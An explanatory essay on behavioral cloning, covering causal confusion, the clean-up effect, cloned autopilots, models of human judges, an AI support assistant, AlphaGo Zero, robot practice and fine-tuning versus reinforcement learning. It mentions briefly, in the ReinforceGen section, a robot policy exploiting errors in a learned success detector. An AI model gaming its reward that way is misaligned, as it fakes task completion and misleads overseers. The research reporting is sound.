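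Such a mistake can fit the record well. In an invented example, a driver makes ten stops in 1,000 moments of driving and brakes for 20 moments each time. The rule "do what you did a moment ago" is wrong only when she starts or stops braking, which happens 20 times, so it matches her actions 98 percent of the time. But a program that follows this rule and sets off without braking will never brake.

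To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations of five tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and the video game Pong. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which for the video games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks predicted the expert almost perfectly on recorded examples they had not trained on. When the networks took control, those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action played worse even though it predicted the expert more accurately.

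*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the researchers had planted the misleading signal themselves, but argues that the same thing happens naturally whenever a program is given information about what came before. Some evidence for this comes from an experiment that de Haan and colleagues cite, in which programs drove a car in a realistic video game. A program given the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than one without it, but when it drove, it covered only about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions as the other program.

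More demonstrations help if they contain enough cases in which the shortcut and the true cause disagree. The invented record has 20 such moments, and a rule based on pedestrians would get all of them right, so training on a long enough record should eventually favor that rule. But sometimes the shortcut fits perfectly. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a program that can produce part of its required output exactly by copying one of its inputs. No other rule can fit that part better, so training won't favor one however much data there is. The paper mentions that some earlier researchers attributed such failures to the way a program's actions change the inputs it receives, not to confusion about causes. Under either explanation, the record lacks the situations that would expose the shortcut, and each known case has so far needed its own remedy or an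 expert available to help.

De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that uses information missing from the recorded demonstrations. They trained a single network that could act on any selection of its inputs. To find out which selection worked, they either ran the network and scored the results or asked the expert about situations where different selections led to different actions. A few dozen scored runs were enough for the hopping robot and for a simulated car on a hill. In the video games, scored runs helped but questions to the expert did not.

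### One behavior, several goals

Even a record of everything the expert responded to would not be enough to determine her goal. Suppose a courier always takes the canal path to the same address.

| Route | Minutes | Busy junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Canal path | 12 | 2 |
| High street | 15 | 9 |
| Ring road | 20 | 4 |

A courier who wants to save time would take the canal path, and so would one who wants to avoid busy junctions. The canal path scores highest whether the reward is minus the number of minutes or minus the number of busy junctions. A thousand more recorded trips along it would leave the two goals equally plausible. If the canal path closes, however, the courier who wants to save time takes the high street, while the one who wants to avoid busy junctions takes the ring road.

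The ambiguity does no harm while the path stays open. Foster and colleagues assume that the learner never observes the reward, and their guarantee holds for any reward within the stated range, because a learner that acts as the expert does receives the same reward. A single recorded trip during a closure would distinguish between the two goals above, but it would not rule out every other goal. A courier who takes the high street that day may be in a hurry or may want to buy lunch there, and asking her one question could settle which.

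### How a copy can outperform its teachers

So far the expert's performance has been the most a copy could hope for. It can do better if it learns from several experts who make different mistakes. Imagine three judges who each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time, independently of one another. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

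If three judges independently choose between two answers, and each is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. With eleven such judges, the figure rises to 92 percent. A program trained on all their answers can learn the most common answer for each kind of case and always give it. If it instead varied its answers in the same proportions as the judges, it would be right only 70 percent of the time.

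The gain from majority voting depends mostly on the judges making independent errors. Three judges who learned from the same teacher and go wrong on the same cases are no better together than alone. If three independent judges are each right only 40 percent of the time, their majority is right 35 percent of the time, so a learner that copies the majority does worse than its teachers. Voting therefore only partly makes up for missing results, because it removes mistakes that few experts share but keeps the ones that most of them make. The same reasoning applies to one expert's random slips, and the resulting gain in consistency is called the *clean-up effect*.

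Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with chess. They trained language models on the moves of games from the website Lichess, using only players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models were given no board or rules and had to predict the text of the next move. A setting called *temperature* controls how much a model's moves vary. Near zero, the model almost always plays the move it rates most likely, and at 1 its moves vary as much as those of the players in the training games. Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strength levels.

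At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1450 to 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions. One would expect this if weaker players mostly choose reasonable moves but blunder at critical moments, each in a different way.

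Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their idealized setting, a model at temperature 1 can't beat the best expert it learned from, because its average score is the average of the experts' scores. At a low enough temperature, it beats them all exactly when the action most common across the experts is better, on average, than what the best single expert does. The experts can have different strengths. Suppose three doctors each know the right treatment for a different third of all diseases and otherwise pick one of ten treatments at random. Each doctor is right 40 percent of the time. For every disease, the right treatment makes up 40 percent of the combined record and each wrong one less than 7 percent, so a program that picks the most common treatment is always right.

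The proof assumes unlimited data, in which every expert might face every situation. Real chess games are almost all unique after about 15 moves, so the models must have treated similar positions alike. The researchers attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety, and they found that players in the group rated up to 1500 chose more similar moves. They could measure this only in positions that occur often, mainly in openings and endgames. The third model may also have failed because a model of its size can learn only so much from lists of moves. Training a larger model on the same games would help to distinguish the two explanations.

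## Programs built from recorded expert decisions

Programs were outperforming the people they copied as early as the 1960s. Donald Michie, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, and his colleague R. A. Chambers simulated a pole hinged to a cart on a short track. A player pushed the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. Their program, BOXES, sorted the possible situations into boxes and counted how often the player pushed each way in each one. When it took over, it always made the more frequent push. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* (1995), Michie quotes their 1969 comment that the human's errors are "averaged out", so that even a mediocre player can give rise to a much better program. Consistency matters because a single bad push can make the pole fall. A player who pushes the right way 95 percent of the time has only a 36 percent chance of getting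 through 20 critical moments without a mistake.

Michie was mainly interested in skills that people cannot describe. With Michael Bain and Jean Hayes-Michie, he returned to pole balancing in *Cognitive Models from Subcognitive Skills* (1990), where "subcognitive" means working below the level of awareness. In *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (1997), Bratko credits Michie with coining the term "behavioural cloning" in 1993. Michie wrote in a chapter, *Knowledge, Learning and Machine Intelligence* (1993), that clones were more dependable and easier to understand than the experts they came from. Cloning therefore aimed to produce both a program that could do the job and a readable account of how the expert did it.

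### A skill two students could not write down

Bratko describes an experiment that compares the two ways of getting a skill into a program. Eight students learned to control the pole and cart without knowing what they were controlling. They saw only four bars on a screen, showing the position and speed of the cart and the angle and turning speed of the pole. They had 150 attempts to bring the cart to the middle of the track and keep it there for two seconds, in a simulation running at one-eighth speed. Two students who had succeeded at least once then tried to write their method as a program. After about a week and many versions, their best version moved the cart to the middle but then let the pole fall.

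The task is simple enough that an engineer can do it with one line of code that multiplies each of the four quantities by a fixed number and adds up the results. The students reported that some of their decisions were reflexes they were probably unaware of. They had also relied on how long a bar had gone without changing direction, but their programs received only the current values and so could not use this.

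One of the students, Andrej Zalar, had not produced a working controller after a week of introspection. He later gave a learning program two ten-second recordings of his own runs, and it produced several controllers that worked. The comparison with his handwritten programs is not quite fair, because by then he knew what he was controlling, could watch an animation of it and took special care to drive cleanly.

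The clone, however, reversed its push about five times as often as Zalar did, and the pole moved much as it does under the engineer's formula. To find out what Zalar was doing, Bratko replaced the numbers in the record with things a person can see, such as which way the pole leans and whether it is rising or falling, and added the previous push. The new rules describe someone who keeps pushing one way until about the moment the pole comes upright, which lets it swing back and forth. They do not mention the cart, but Bratko found in the simulator that reversing the push a little earlier on one side than on the other makes the cart drift, which may be how Zalar moved it to the middle.

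### Three pilots and 90,000 actions

Flying is a harder test because it involves several controls and a sequence of different maneuvers. Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, had three people each fly the same route 30 times on a flight simulator. The researchers divided the route into seven stages:

1. Take off and climb to 2,000 feet.
2. Level out and fly to a point 32,000 feet from the start.
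3. Turn right toward a landmark.
4. Turn left, back toward the runway, on reaching the last grid line on the ground.
5. Line up with the runway.
6. Descend toward it.
7. Land.

*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the method most fully. Whenever a pilot moved the stick or changed the thrust or the flaps, the simulator logged the action along with the plane's speed, height, position and angles. Each flight produced up to 1,000 such events, and all the flights together produced about 90,000. A learning program then built *decision trees*, each a series of yes-or-no questions ending in an action. It built one tree for each of four controls in each of the seven stages, so a complete autopilot had 28 trees.

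Some of the trees are very simple. One for takeoff pulls the stick back when the plane is moving and its nose is no more than four degrees up. The nose ends up at about 11 degrees, close to the pilot's usual angle, because the autopilot acts after a delay. In a simplified version of the left turn, one tree rolls the plane to the left until it tilts by eight degrees, and another pulls the nose up once the tilt passes two degrees. Neither tree refers to the other, but they work together because the roll produces the tilt that triggers the second tree.

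The autopilots completed the whole route, from takeoff to landing. This supports the prediction that copying is enough for routine sequences, although the autopilots had a good deal of human help. The researchers defined the stages and wrote the code that recognized when one ended and the next began. The trees only had to learn what to do within each stage.

Each autopilot learned from a single pilot because the three had different styles. To stay at the same height, a pilot can adjust the throttle, since a faster plane gets more lift, or make regular small changes to the angle of the nose. A program that learned from both kinds of pilot might use half of each method. Michie reports that in four research areas, including telephone scheduling and crane control, the best clones each learned from one person's record. Zhang and colleagues found that variety among chess players made a program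 stronger, which seems to conflict with Michie's report. But chess players who make different mistakes often agree on the good move, whereas two pilots can both fly correctly and still give a program contradictory examples.

### Gaps in the flight log

A pilot reacts to something he saw a moment ago, but the log doesn't record what it was or when he saw it. Sammut and colleagues dealt with this by pairing each action with the state of the plane a fixed time earlier, and by delaying the autopilot's actions by the same amount. They guessed the length of the delay. Bain and Sammut note that a response to a sudden event takes at least a second, but that pilots usually anticipate where the plane will be and prepare their response in advance. The pilot is then responding to his own prediction, which can't be recovered by choosing a single delay.

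For the descent, the researchers told the pilots to choose an aiming point near the start of the runway and fly toward it. A pilot who does this watches whether the point drifts up or down in the window. The log contained values the simulator calculated, including the plane's height and its distance from the runway, but not where the aiming point appeared on the screen, so the program had to find a substitute for that cue. The missing information was not tacit, since the researchers themselves had told the pilots to use an aiming point.

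One of the induced rules set the thrust according to the airspeed, although thrust largely determines airspeed. The two go together in the log because pilots open the throttle to fly faster. A program that follows such a rule could leave the power low because the plane is slow, which is an early case of what de Haan and colleagues later called causal confusion. Because the trees are readable, anyone who knows about aircraft can see that the rule is backward, but the same mistake would be much harder to find in a neural network.

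Researchers also had to decide what counted as an example. Pilots push the stick to one side and then let it return to the center, and the log recorded every position on the way. The researchers used a filter to keep only the extreme and steady positions, because most of the record would otherwise have shown the stick moving between them.

The flight experiments led to the remark that good pilots are bad teachers. A smooth pilot's log, like the good cyclist's, contains few recoveries from trouble, while a clumsier pilot's mistakes produce more of them. Bain and Sammut write that a clone can fail completely in situations outside its training data, and that disturbing the plane during recording helps somewhat. The experimenters ran into this problem almost 20 years before Ross and colleagues analyzed it with their bounds.

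### A smoother pilot that was easily upset

The autopilots flew more smoothly than their trainers, as the pole-balancing programs had. Bain and Sammut attribute this clean-up effect to how the researchers built the trees. A pilot who is inconsistent or stops paying attention makes unnecessary movements and then has to correct them. These rare actions form small branches of a tree. The researchers cut back the branches until the plane could no longer fly properly, then kept the smallest tree that still worked.

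Greater consistency can worsen a clone's performance. Michie describes a version of the pole task in which players scored points for driving the cart back and forth across the middle of the track. The clone of an expert kept the cart near the middle, as the expert did, but balanced the pole so steadily that the cart seldom crossed the line, and it scored poorly. The expert's small errors and corrections had been carrying the cart across. Michie wrote that nobody had told the clone what its exercise was for "besides mimicry". The record had missing reasons, in the terms introduced at the beginning, and the clean-up effect removed helpful behavior along with the unhelpful.

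Michie and Camacho (1994) made the most ambitious early claim in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*. They reported that an autopilot assembled from 72 learned behaviors flew a simulated F-16 under tighter control than the human pilot. Camacho and Michie then published *Behavioral Cloning: A Correction* in *AI Magazine* 16(2) (1995). In *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, Camacho and Brazdil (2001) wrote that both the F-16 experiments and those in *Learning to Fly* had revealed a lack of robustness. This is compatible with the clean-up effect, because a program can hold a plane steadier than a person does in familiar conditions and still lose control after a disturbance that the person would have handled.

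Michie reported similarly mixed results in a 1995 review. Researchers had built successful clones in all four areas and observed the clean-up effect in each. But they could not reliably get a working clone from a given set of data, and the clones often failed when the task changed. Two years later, Bratko described much the same evidence more modestly, writing that the clean-up effect had been observed "occasionally".

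Rui Camacho spent several more years on the F-16. For the experiments that Camacho and Brazdil report, he flew 90 level left turns himself, with randomly chosen targets for height, bank angle and final heading. He flew by instruments alone, with the landscape switched off, to make him less likely to use cues missing from the log. The program received the targets as well as the state of the plane. One part of it decided whether anything needed correcting and another chose the size of the correction, so it no longer had to learn a control setting for every situation.

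Moments when the pilot left the controls alone outnumbered the others by 36 to 1, so a program that never touched the controls would have matched him about 97 percent of the time. Camacho and Brazdil therefore trained the first part on equal numbers of both kinds. They then measured how far the plane strayed from its targets on average. These are the results for the half of the missions they had not used for training:

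| | Height (feet) | Rate of climb (feet per minute) | Bank angle (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 21 | 194 | 0.71 |
| Simple decision trees | 34 | 94 | 0.5 |
| Trees containing formulas | 14 | 104 | 0.4 |

The simple trees completed all 90 missions, and the trees with formulas stayed closer to every target than the pilot did. This is good evidence for the clean-up effect, though it comes from one pilot performing one maneuver. Camacho and Brazdil also tried a third version made of logical rules. It predicted the pilot's recorded actions slightly better than the trees with formulas did, but flying it showed that it was the worse clone. It could not complete all the missions, mainly because its equations produced extreme control movements in conditions outside the training data.

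Isaac and Sammut also restored the goals that the record left out. In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* (2003), their program learned the pilot's intermediate targets separately from the skill of reaching them, and could then reuse its maneuvers on a new route. In *Augmenting Flight Training with AI to Efficiently Train Pilots* (2024), Guevarra, Das and colleagues cloned the behavior of qualified instructors and used the clone to detect students' errors in straight and level flight. A clone with no representation of goals can detect that a student flew differently from an instructor, but not whether the difference matters.

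### Linear models of human judges

Many experts judge one case at a time. They can often name what they look at but can't explain how they combine it. Michie describes a loan officer who happily discussed particular clients but was reluctant to generalize. To get around this, companies asked experts for the relevant features and a set of example cases, then used a learning program to derive the rule. One Swedish system for advising on sales tax had about 3,000 rules in more than 150 small modules.

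Psychologists had been modeling such judgments since before 1970, with simpler mathematics. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalyzed the work of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients. They had 861 patients' scores on a personality questionnaire, with 11 scores for each patient. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula of the form

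$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_{11}x_{11},$$

where $x_1$ to $x_{11}$ are a patient's scores and the $b$'s are weights chosen to make $\hat{y}$ as close as possible to that psychologist's own judgments. The patients' actual diagnoses played no part in the fitting. When he then compared everyone with the actual diagnoses, the formulas were generally more accurate than the psychologists they came from, and this held even for patients whose cases had not been used to fit them.

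The gain was small. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes collected results from several such studies. The figures below are average correlations with the true outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction. The random weights had random sizes, but Dawes kept the direction of each cue's effect. For example, better test scores always raised a student's predicted grades.

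| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the weights taken from the judges, or better. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, had already concluded that these models succeed because they are linear, not because they capture anything special about the judge. The expert's useful contribution seems to have been knowing which cues to look at and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. When researchers had data on outcomes, they could usually do considerably better by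 fitting a model to those outcomes than by copying a judge. For diagnosis, this raised the correlation from 0.31 to 0.46.

A standard equation separates the reasons why a judge succeeds or fails:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $r_a$ is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes. $R_e$ measures how well a linear formula can predict the outcomes from the cues, $R_s$ how well a second linear formula can predict the judgments from the same cues, and $G$ how closely the two formulas agree. $C$ is the correlation between the two formulas' errors, so it is positive if the judge knows something useful that the linear model leaves out. The model of the judge has an accuracy of $G R_e$. The judge's own accuracy is $G R_e R_s$ plus whatever the extra knowledge contributes, and $R_s$ is less than 1 for anyone who is not perfectly consistent.

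Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth estimated these quantities in *Determinants of Linear Judgment*, a 2008 meta-analysis of 249 tasks from 86 articles. On average, $G$, $R_e$ and $R_s$ were all about 0.8, and the judges' accuracy was 0.56. A model with average values of $G$ and $R_e$ would have an accuracy of $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, so replacing the typical judge with a model would help somewhat. The judge would beat that model only if $C$ exceeded about 0.36. Goldberg found that his psychologists' judgments contained some valid information that the linear formulas missed, but not enough to make up for the judgments' inconsistency.

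The meta-analysis also covered experiments in which people learned such tasks. The most effective feedback was information about the task itself, such as how each cue relates to the outcome. Like the toolmaking experiments, this supports the use of explanation, although the skills are very different.

Copying experts' judgments works well under fairly narrow conditions. The same question comes up repeatedly, someone has already listed the cues, and a higher value on a cue usually favors the same answer. The program's decisions also don't affect which cases it gets next. A wrong diagnosis does not change the next patient's questionnaire, so errors don't compound as they can for a pilot, who sees different things after a wrong turn. People still have to do the hardest part, which is noticing when something outside the list of cues matters. Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book started this line of research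 by showing that statistical formulas did at least as well as clinicians, gave the example of a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula will predict that he goes this week too, even if he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare to be on the list of cues, so anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula.

### An assistant trained on support chats

Customer support combines repeated questions with conversations that can go wrong in many ways. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a company that sells business software. The company gave agents an AI assistant at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant followed each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. The researchers compared changes in agents' work after they received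 the assistant with changes over the same period among agents who did not yet have it.

Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained around 30 percent, and the quality of their work also improved. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. The most skilled and experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. One would expect this from a program that had learned from the best agents, because its suggestions contained little they did not know and were sometimes worse than their own replies.

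Other results suggest that the assistant spread the habits of the best agents. After it arrived, weaker agents changed the way they wrote more than strong ones did, and the two groups' messages became more alike. Agents who followed more of its suggestions gained more. The similar wording could come from agents sending the same suggested text, but when the system was down, agents who had used it for some time still worked faster than before they had it, so they had apparently learned something they could use without help. Part of the gain may have had nothing to do with copying, because the assistant also found relevant pages in the company's technical documentation.

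The assistant was only partly an example of behavior cloning, because its training data included results that a plain record lacks. Its developers started with a language model from OpenAI's GPT family and trained it on past chats labeled with whether the problem had been solved, how long it took and whether the agent was one of the company's top performers. The study cannot show how much of the improvement came from these labels, because no agents received an assistant trained without them.

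The agents gained most on moderately rare problems. They already knew how to handle common ones, and the assistant had too few past chats to learn from on the rarest. The supply of good examples may also shrink. The company did not pay its best agents for the use of their chats, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond point out that these agents may have less reason to work out new solutions once the assistant does most of the answering. If the best agents also come to rely on its suggestions, chats about new problems will lack the kind of expert answers it was trained on.

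## Experiments comparing imitation with practice, correction and explanation in machines

People who build their own programs, unlike the researchers who studied the support chats, can train the same program in several ways, varying what it learns from and keeping everything else as similar as possible.

### Human games and self-play in Go

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained two neural networks of the same design to play the board game Go. One learned from recorded games between amateurs. The other, part of AlphaGo Zero (a forerunner of AlphaZero), was given only the rules, started with random moves and learned by playing against itself.

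Each network gives every possible move $a$ a probability $p_a$. It also predicts the result of the game as a number $v$ between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. Apart from a term that keeps the network's adjustable numbers small, training minimizes

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a,$$

where $z$ is the actual result and $\pi_a$ is the target for move $a$. For the network that copied people, the target was 1 for the move the person played and 0 for all the others. The second term is then the behavior-cloning formula with its sign reversed. AlphaGo Zero took its targets from a search. It ran 1,600 simulations before each move, and the moves it explored most got the highest targets. So the self-play network was imitating too, but it imitated its own search, which usually finds better moves than the network does alone. As the network improved, the search improved with it.

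| After three days of training | Copied human games | Learned from self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals' moves predicted correctly | 54.3 percent | 49.0 percent |
| Error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The self-play network was worse at predicting professionals' moves, but the player built on it overtook the one built on human games within 24 hours. (According to one sentence in the manuscript, the human-trained network was better at predicting winners, but the table shows the opposite.) Agreement with experts is therefore a poor measure of skill, as in the Pong experiment.

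The human examples came from amateurs, so the experiment did not measure how well a network could play by copying only the best professionals. AlphaGo Zero also had advantages that few real tasks offer. It could simulate the game perfectly, it always learned who had won, and it played 4.9 million games in three days. Much of its strength came from searching during play; a larger version was rated 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without.

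Self-play was slow to find some things that people learn early. Human beginners at Go soon meet the "ladder", a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board, and a teacher can explain it in a minute or two. AlphaGo Zero learned to play ladders only much later in its training.

### Robots that practice after watching

A robot can't play millions of games against itself, so engineers usually start with demonstrations and add practice later. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, did this with a model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. They work at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, and their method has four steps:

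1. A robot that has already learned from demonstrations attempts the task. A person records whether it succeeded, and sometimes takes control to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict how many more steps the robot needs to finish, and counts a failure as a very long time.
3. This network marks each recorded action as good or bad, depending on how much closer to success it brought the robot.
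4. The robot's policy trains on all the actions, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot goes to work, the engineers set the mark to "good".

If the predicted time to finish falls from 100 steps to 80 while the robot takes 10 steps, the robot is 10 steps ahead of the prediction. If the prediction is still 100 afterward, the robot has wasted those 10 steps. The second network serves the same function as the critic in Stuart Dreyfus's account of skill, except that it evaluates a run of steps at once.

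| Task | Practice | Change from demonstrations alone |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 unaided attempts | 50 percent more items folded per hour |
| Assembling boxes | Two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections | Twice as many boxes per hour |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar up | Two rounds of 600 unaided attempts | 97 percent success from a starting position in which the robot had often failed |

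Practice also more than doubled hourly output in making espresso and folding more varied laundry, and roughly halved failures. With T-shirts and shorts, the robot already succeeded nearly every time after demonstrations alone, so practice mainly made it faster. One wouldn't expect copying to bring that extra speed, since the demonstrators had to work the arms by remote control.

The data from practice alone were not enough. Amin and colleagues tried two other learning methods on the same data, but neither improved much on the policy learned from demonstrations. Copying the robot's past attempts would have been even worse because, as Physical Intelligence points out, the robot would learn to repeat its mistakes.

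Amin and colleagues used corrections for large mistakes and left the finer details to unaided practice. This is a more limited role than the theory of interactive imitation suggests, since the theory assumes that the expert's action is right. In practice, taking over from a moving robot is disruptive, corrections vary in quality, and a person can't easily make the robot a little faster.

Their comparisons do not include a robot given a similar number of extra demonstrations instead of practice, so some of the improvement may simply come from more data. People also had to judge each attempt and set up the next one.

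Zhou, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *ReinforceGen*, also measured what practice adds. They started with 10 human demonstrations, had a computer generate many variations and trained a clone on the result. The clone then learned small adjustments to its movements through reinforcement learning. The full system succeeded about 80 percent of the time or more on every task in a simulated benchmark. The further training raised performance by 89 percent on average, an increase that would take a policy from 42 percent to about 80.

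The same project had a familiar problem with learning from a score. A network can learn to detect when the robot has finished a step, but it makes errors, and reinforcement learning can exploit them by finding movements that the network wrongly classifies as finished. Zhou and colleagues therefore used a hand-written test for success in this part of the training.

Practice seems most useful for the parts of a task that need precision. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives the example of a screwdriver, which is easy to pick up but hard to line up with a tiny screw. People learning darts have the same trouble with the release.

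### How many demonstrations a robot needs

The simplest alternative to practice is to collect more demonstrations. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) reports that several large cloning systems used an average of 175 to 250 demonstrations per task. To find out what a robot could do with fewer, the researchers gave a robot arm between 1 and 50 demonstrations of each of 12 tasks. They also tested it on 8 tasks with objects it had not seen before.

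One method trained a single cloned policy for the whole movement. The others divided each task into getting the hand into position and then handling the object. The simplest of these looked up the recorded demonstration that best matched the instruction and the object's shape, moved the hand to the corresponding position and replayed the recorded motion, without training a policy to produce movements. With three demonstrations per task, this method did better than any of the others did with 50.

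The three recordings must therefore have contained most of what the robot needed, but the cloned policies failed to capture it. When a clone fails after a handful of examples, the training method may be at fault rather than the recordings. The replay method did have some human help, because engineers divided the task into two phases, much as the researchers who cloned pilots' behavior had divided the flight into stages.

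The single policy improved fastest between 10 and 50 demonstrations, while the methods that divided the task were leveling off. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect it to overtake them with enough data, because it can keep learning things that the fixed division rules out. Replay is also limited because the robot cannot react if the object slips. Each success rate comes from only 24 or 36 trials, but replay's advantage was consistent.

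Replay also worked better on unfamiliar objects when the researchers spread 150 demonstrations over more objects, because one of the demonstrations was more likely to be a close match. They then taught the robot 1,000 tasks from one demonstration each, which took less than 24 hours of a person's time.

### Learning from other people's corrections

Adding more demonstrations of smooth performance does not show a learner the situations that experts avoid. In *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*, Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026) tested whether a program could learn about those situations by watching an expert correct someone else.

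The experiment used a grid of 20 by 20 squares, including some penalty squares. Each ordinary step loses 1 point, a step onto a penalty square loses 20, and reaching the goal earns 100. A detour that adds ten ordinary steps therefore loses far fewer points than crossing three penalty squares. The expert knows where the penalty squares are, but the novice doesn't and heads straight for the goal. If the novice spends two moves in a row on penalty squares, the expert takes over and finishes the route.

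Yu and colleagues trained small language models to continue recorded routes. Some models trained only on experts' routes, while others trained only on novices' routes, with the expert stepping in where necessary. The models had no map, so they had to infer the layout from the routes.

| Test | Models trained on experts alone | Models trained on corrected novices |
|---|---|---|
| The direct route is safe | Did well | Did well |
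| The direct route crosses costly squares | Usually went around them | Walked into them |
| The route starts on a costly square | Failed to produce a valid route | Often produced a valid route, and sometimes the best one |

The bottom row supports the prediction that a program trained on smooth performances will not be able to recover from mistakes. It also qualifies the prediction, because these models learned to recover, at least in part, from a record of somebody else's mistakes and corrections, without practicing.

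In the middle row, models trained on such a record copied the novices' mistakes along with the experts' corrections because nothing in the data marked which was which. Yu and colleagues then added a marker wherever a novice or an expert began to act. In one set of 100,000 routes, only 500 showed an expert acting alone from the start. Models trained on this set without markers almost never found the best route around the penalized squares. Models trained with markers and prompted for the expert's behavior found it about 30 percent of the time.

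The markers created a new weakness, because the models failed completely when the request left out the word for "expert". Marking only some of the routes made the models less dependent on that word. The researchers also trained models on marked but uncorrected novices. Corrected novices were more useful than uncorrected ones when 5 percent or less of the data showed experts acting alone. Above that level, the corrections made no difference.

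Physical Intelligence used the same technique with its robots. In both cases the program learns from good and bad actions with labels that tell them apart, and the engineer then asks for the good kind. A recording of a hospital ward or a help desk has no such labels, although someone could often add them from personnel records. The grid is far simpler than either workplace, and its imaginary expert always steps in at the same point, so we don't know how much of the benefit would remain with real teachers.

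A teacher with limited time also has to choose which mistakes to correct. In most versions of interactive imitation, the expert corrects whichever failure triggered the request for help. Khanal, A V and Rana (2026), in *DISEIL*, instead grouped a program's failures by where and when they began, then asked the expert for a demonstration aimed at one of the most common groups, starting near the point where things had begun to go wrong. Every method used the same policy, the same expert and the same limit of 20 demonstrations.

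On five simulated tasks, each in two versions, choosing the failure deliberately gave the best average result in nine cases and tied for the best in the tenth. When the task was to open a door using camera images, for example, success rose from 43 percent to 89 percent, compared with 84 percent for the best rival method. The average advantage over the best rival was only 2.8 percentage points. It was largest when the budget was smallest, as one would expect, since an expert with unlimited time would eventually reach every weakness. Most of the experts were programs, and the grouping relied on exact positions that a real robot would have to estimate.

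### Language models under changed rules

Engineers often apply behavioral cloning to language models by training them on example answers, which they call *supervised fine-tuning*. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next word or part of a word. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules changed after training.

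In one task, the model had to combine four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a jack, a 4, a 3 and a 2, one answer under the old rule is $10 \times 3 - 4 - 2$, and one under the new rule is $(11 + 4 - 3) \times 2$. In the other task, the model followed directions through a city, and the commands changed from compass points to "left" and "right". Each task had a version in words and a version with pictures.

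Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some supervised training. These are the scores under the new rules:

| Task | Starting model | After more copying | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, in words | 11.5 percent | 3.4 percent | 15.0 percent |
| Cards, with pictures | 11.2 percent | 5.6 percent | 14.2 percent |
| Navigation, in words | 80.8 percent | 1.3 percent | 91.8 percent |
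| Navigation, with pictures | 35.7 percent | 2.5 percent | 45.0 percent |

The navigation figures count single steps, not whole journeys. Copying made the models worse in every case, and reinforcement learning made them modestly better. Chu and colleagues concluded that copying leads to memorization. The comparison was somewhat uneven, though, because during reinforcement learning the model could read a checker's comments on its answer and try again. The model also needed some initial copying to learn to give answers in a form the checker could read.

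Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, looked more closely at how the copying models failed, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban models learned with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the researchers told them to use numbers instead during testing, their success rate fell to almost zero.

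To see why, Lin and colleagues gave the models the new instructions but scored their answers by the old ones. The models then did nearly as well as in training. They could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the instructions, because these had never changed during training. The researchers fixed this by choosing four random words as the commands in each training example. Models trained this way had to read the instructions, and they handled new commands well. The original demonstrations had left out situations the models needed to see, and more varied demonstrations supplied them without any practice.

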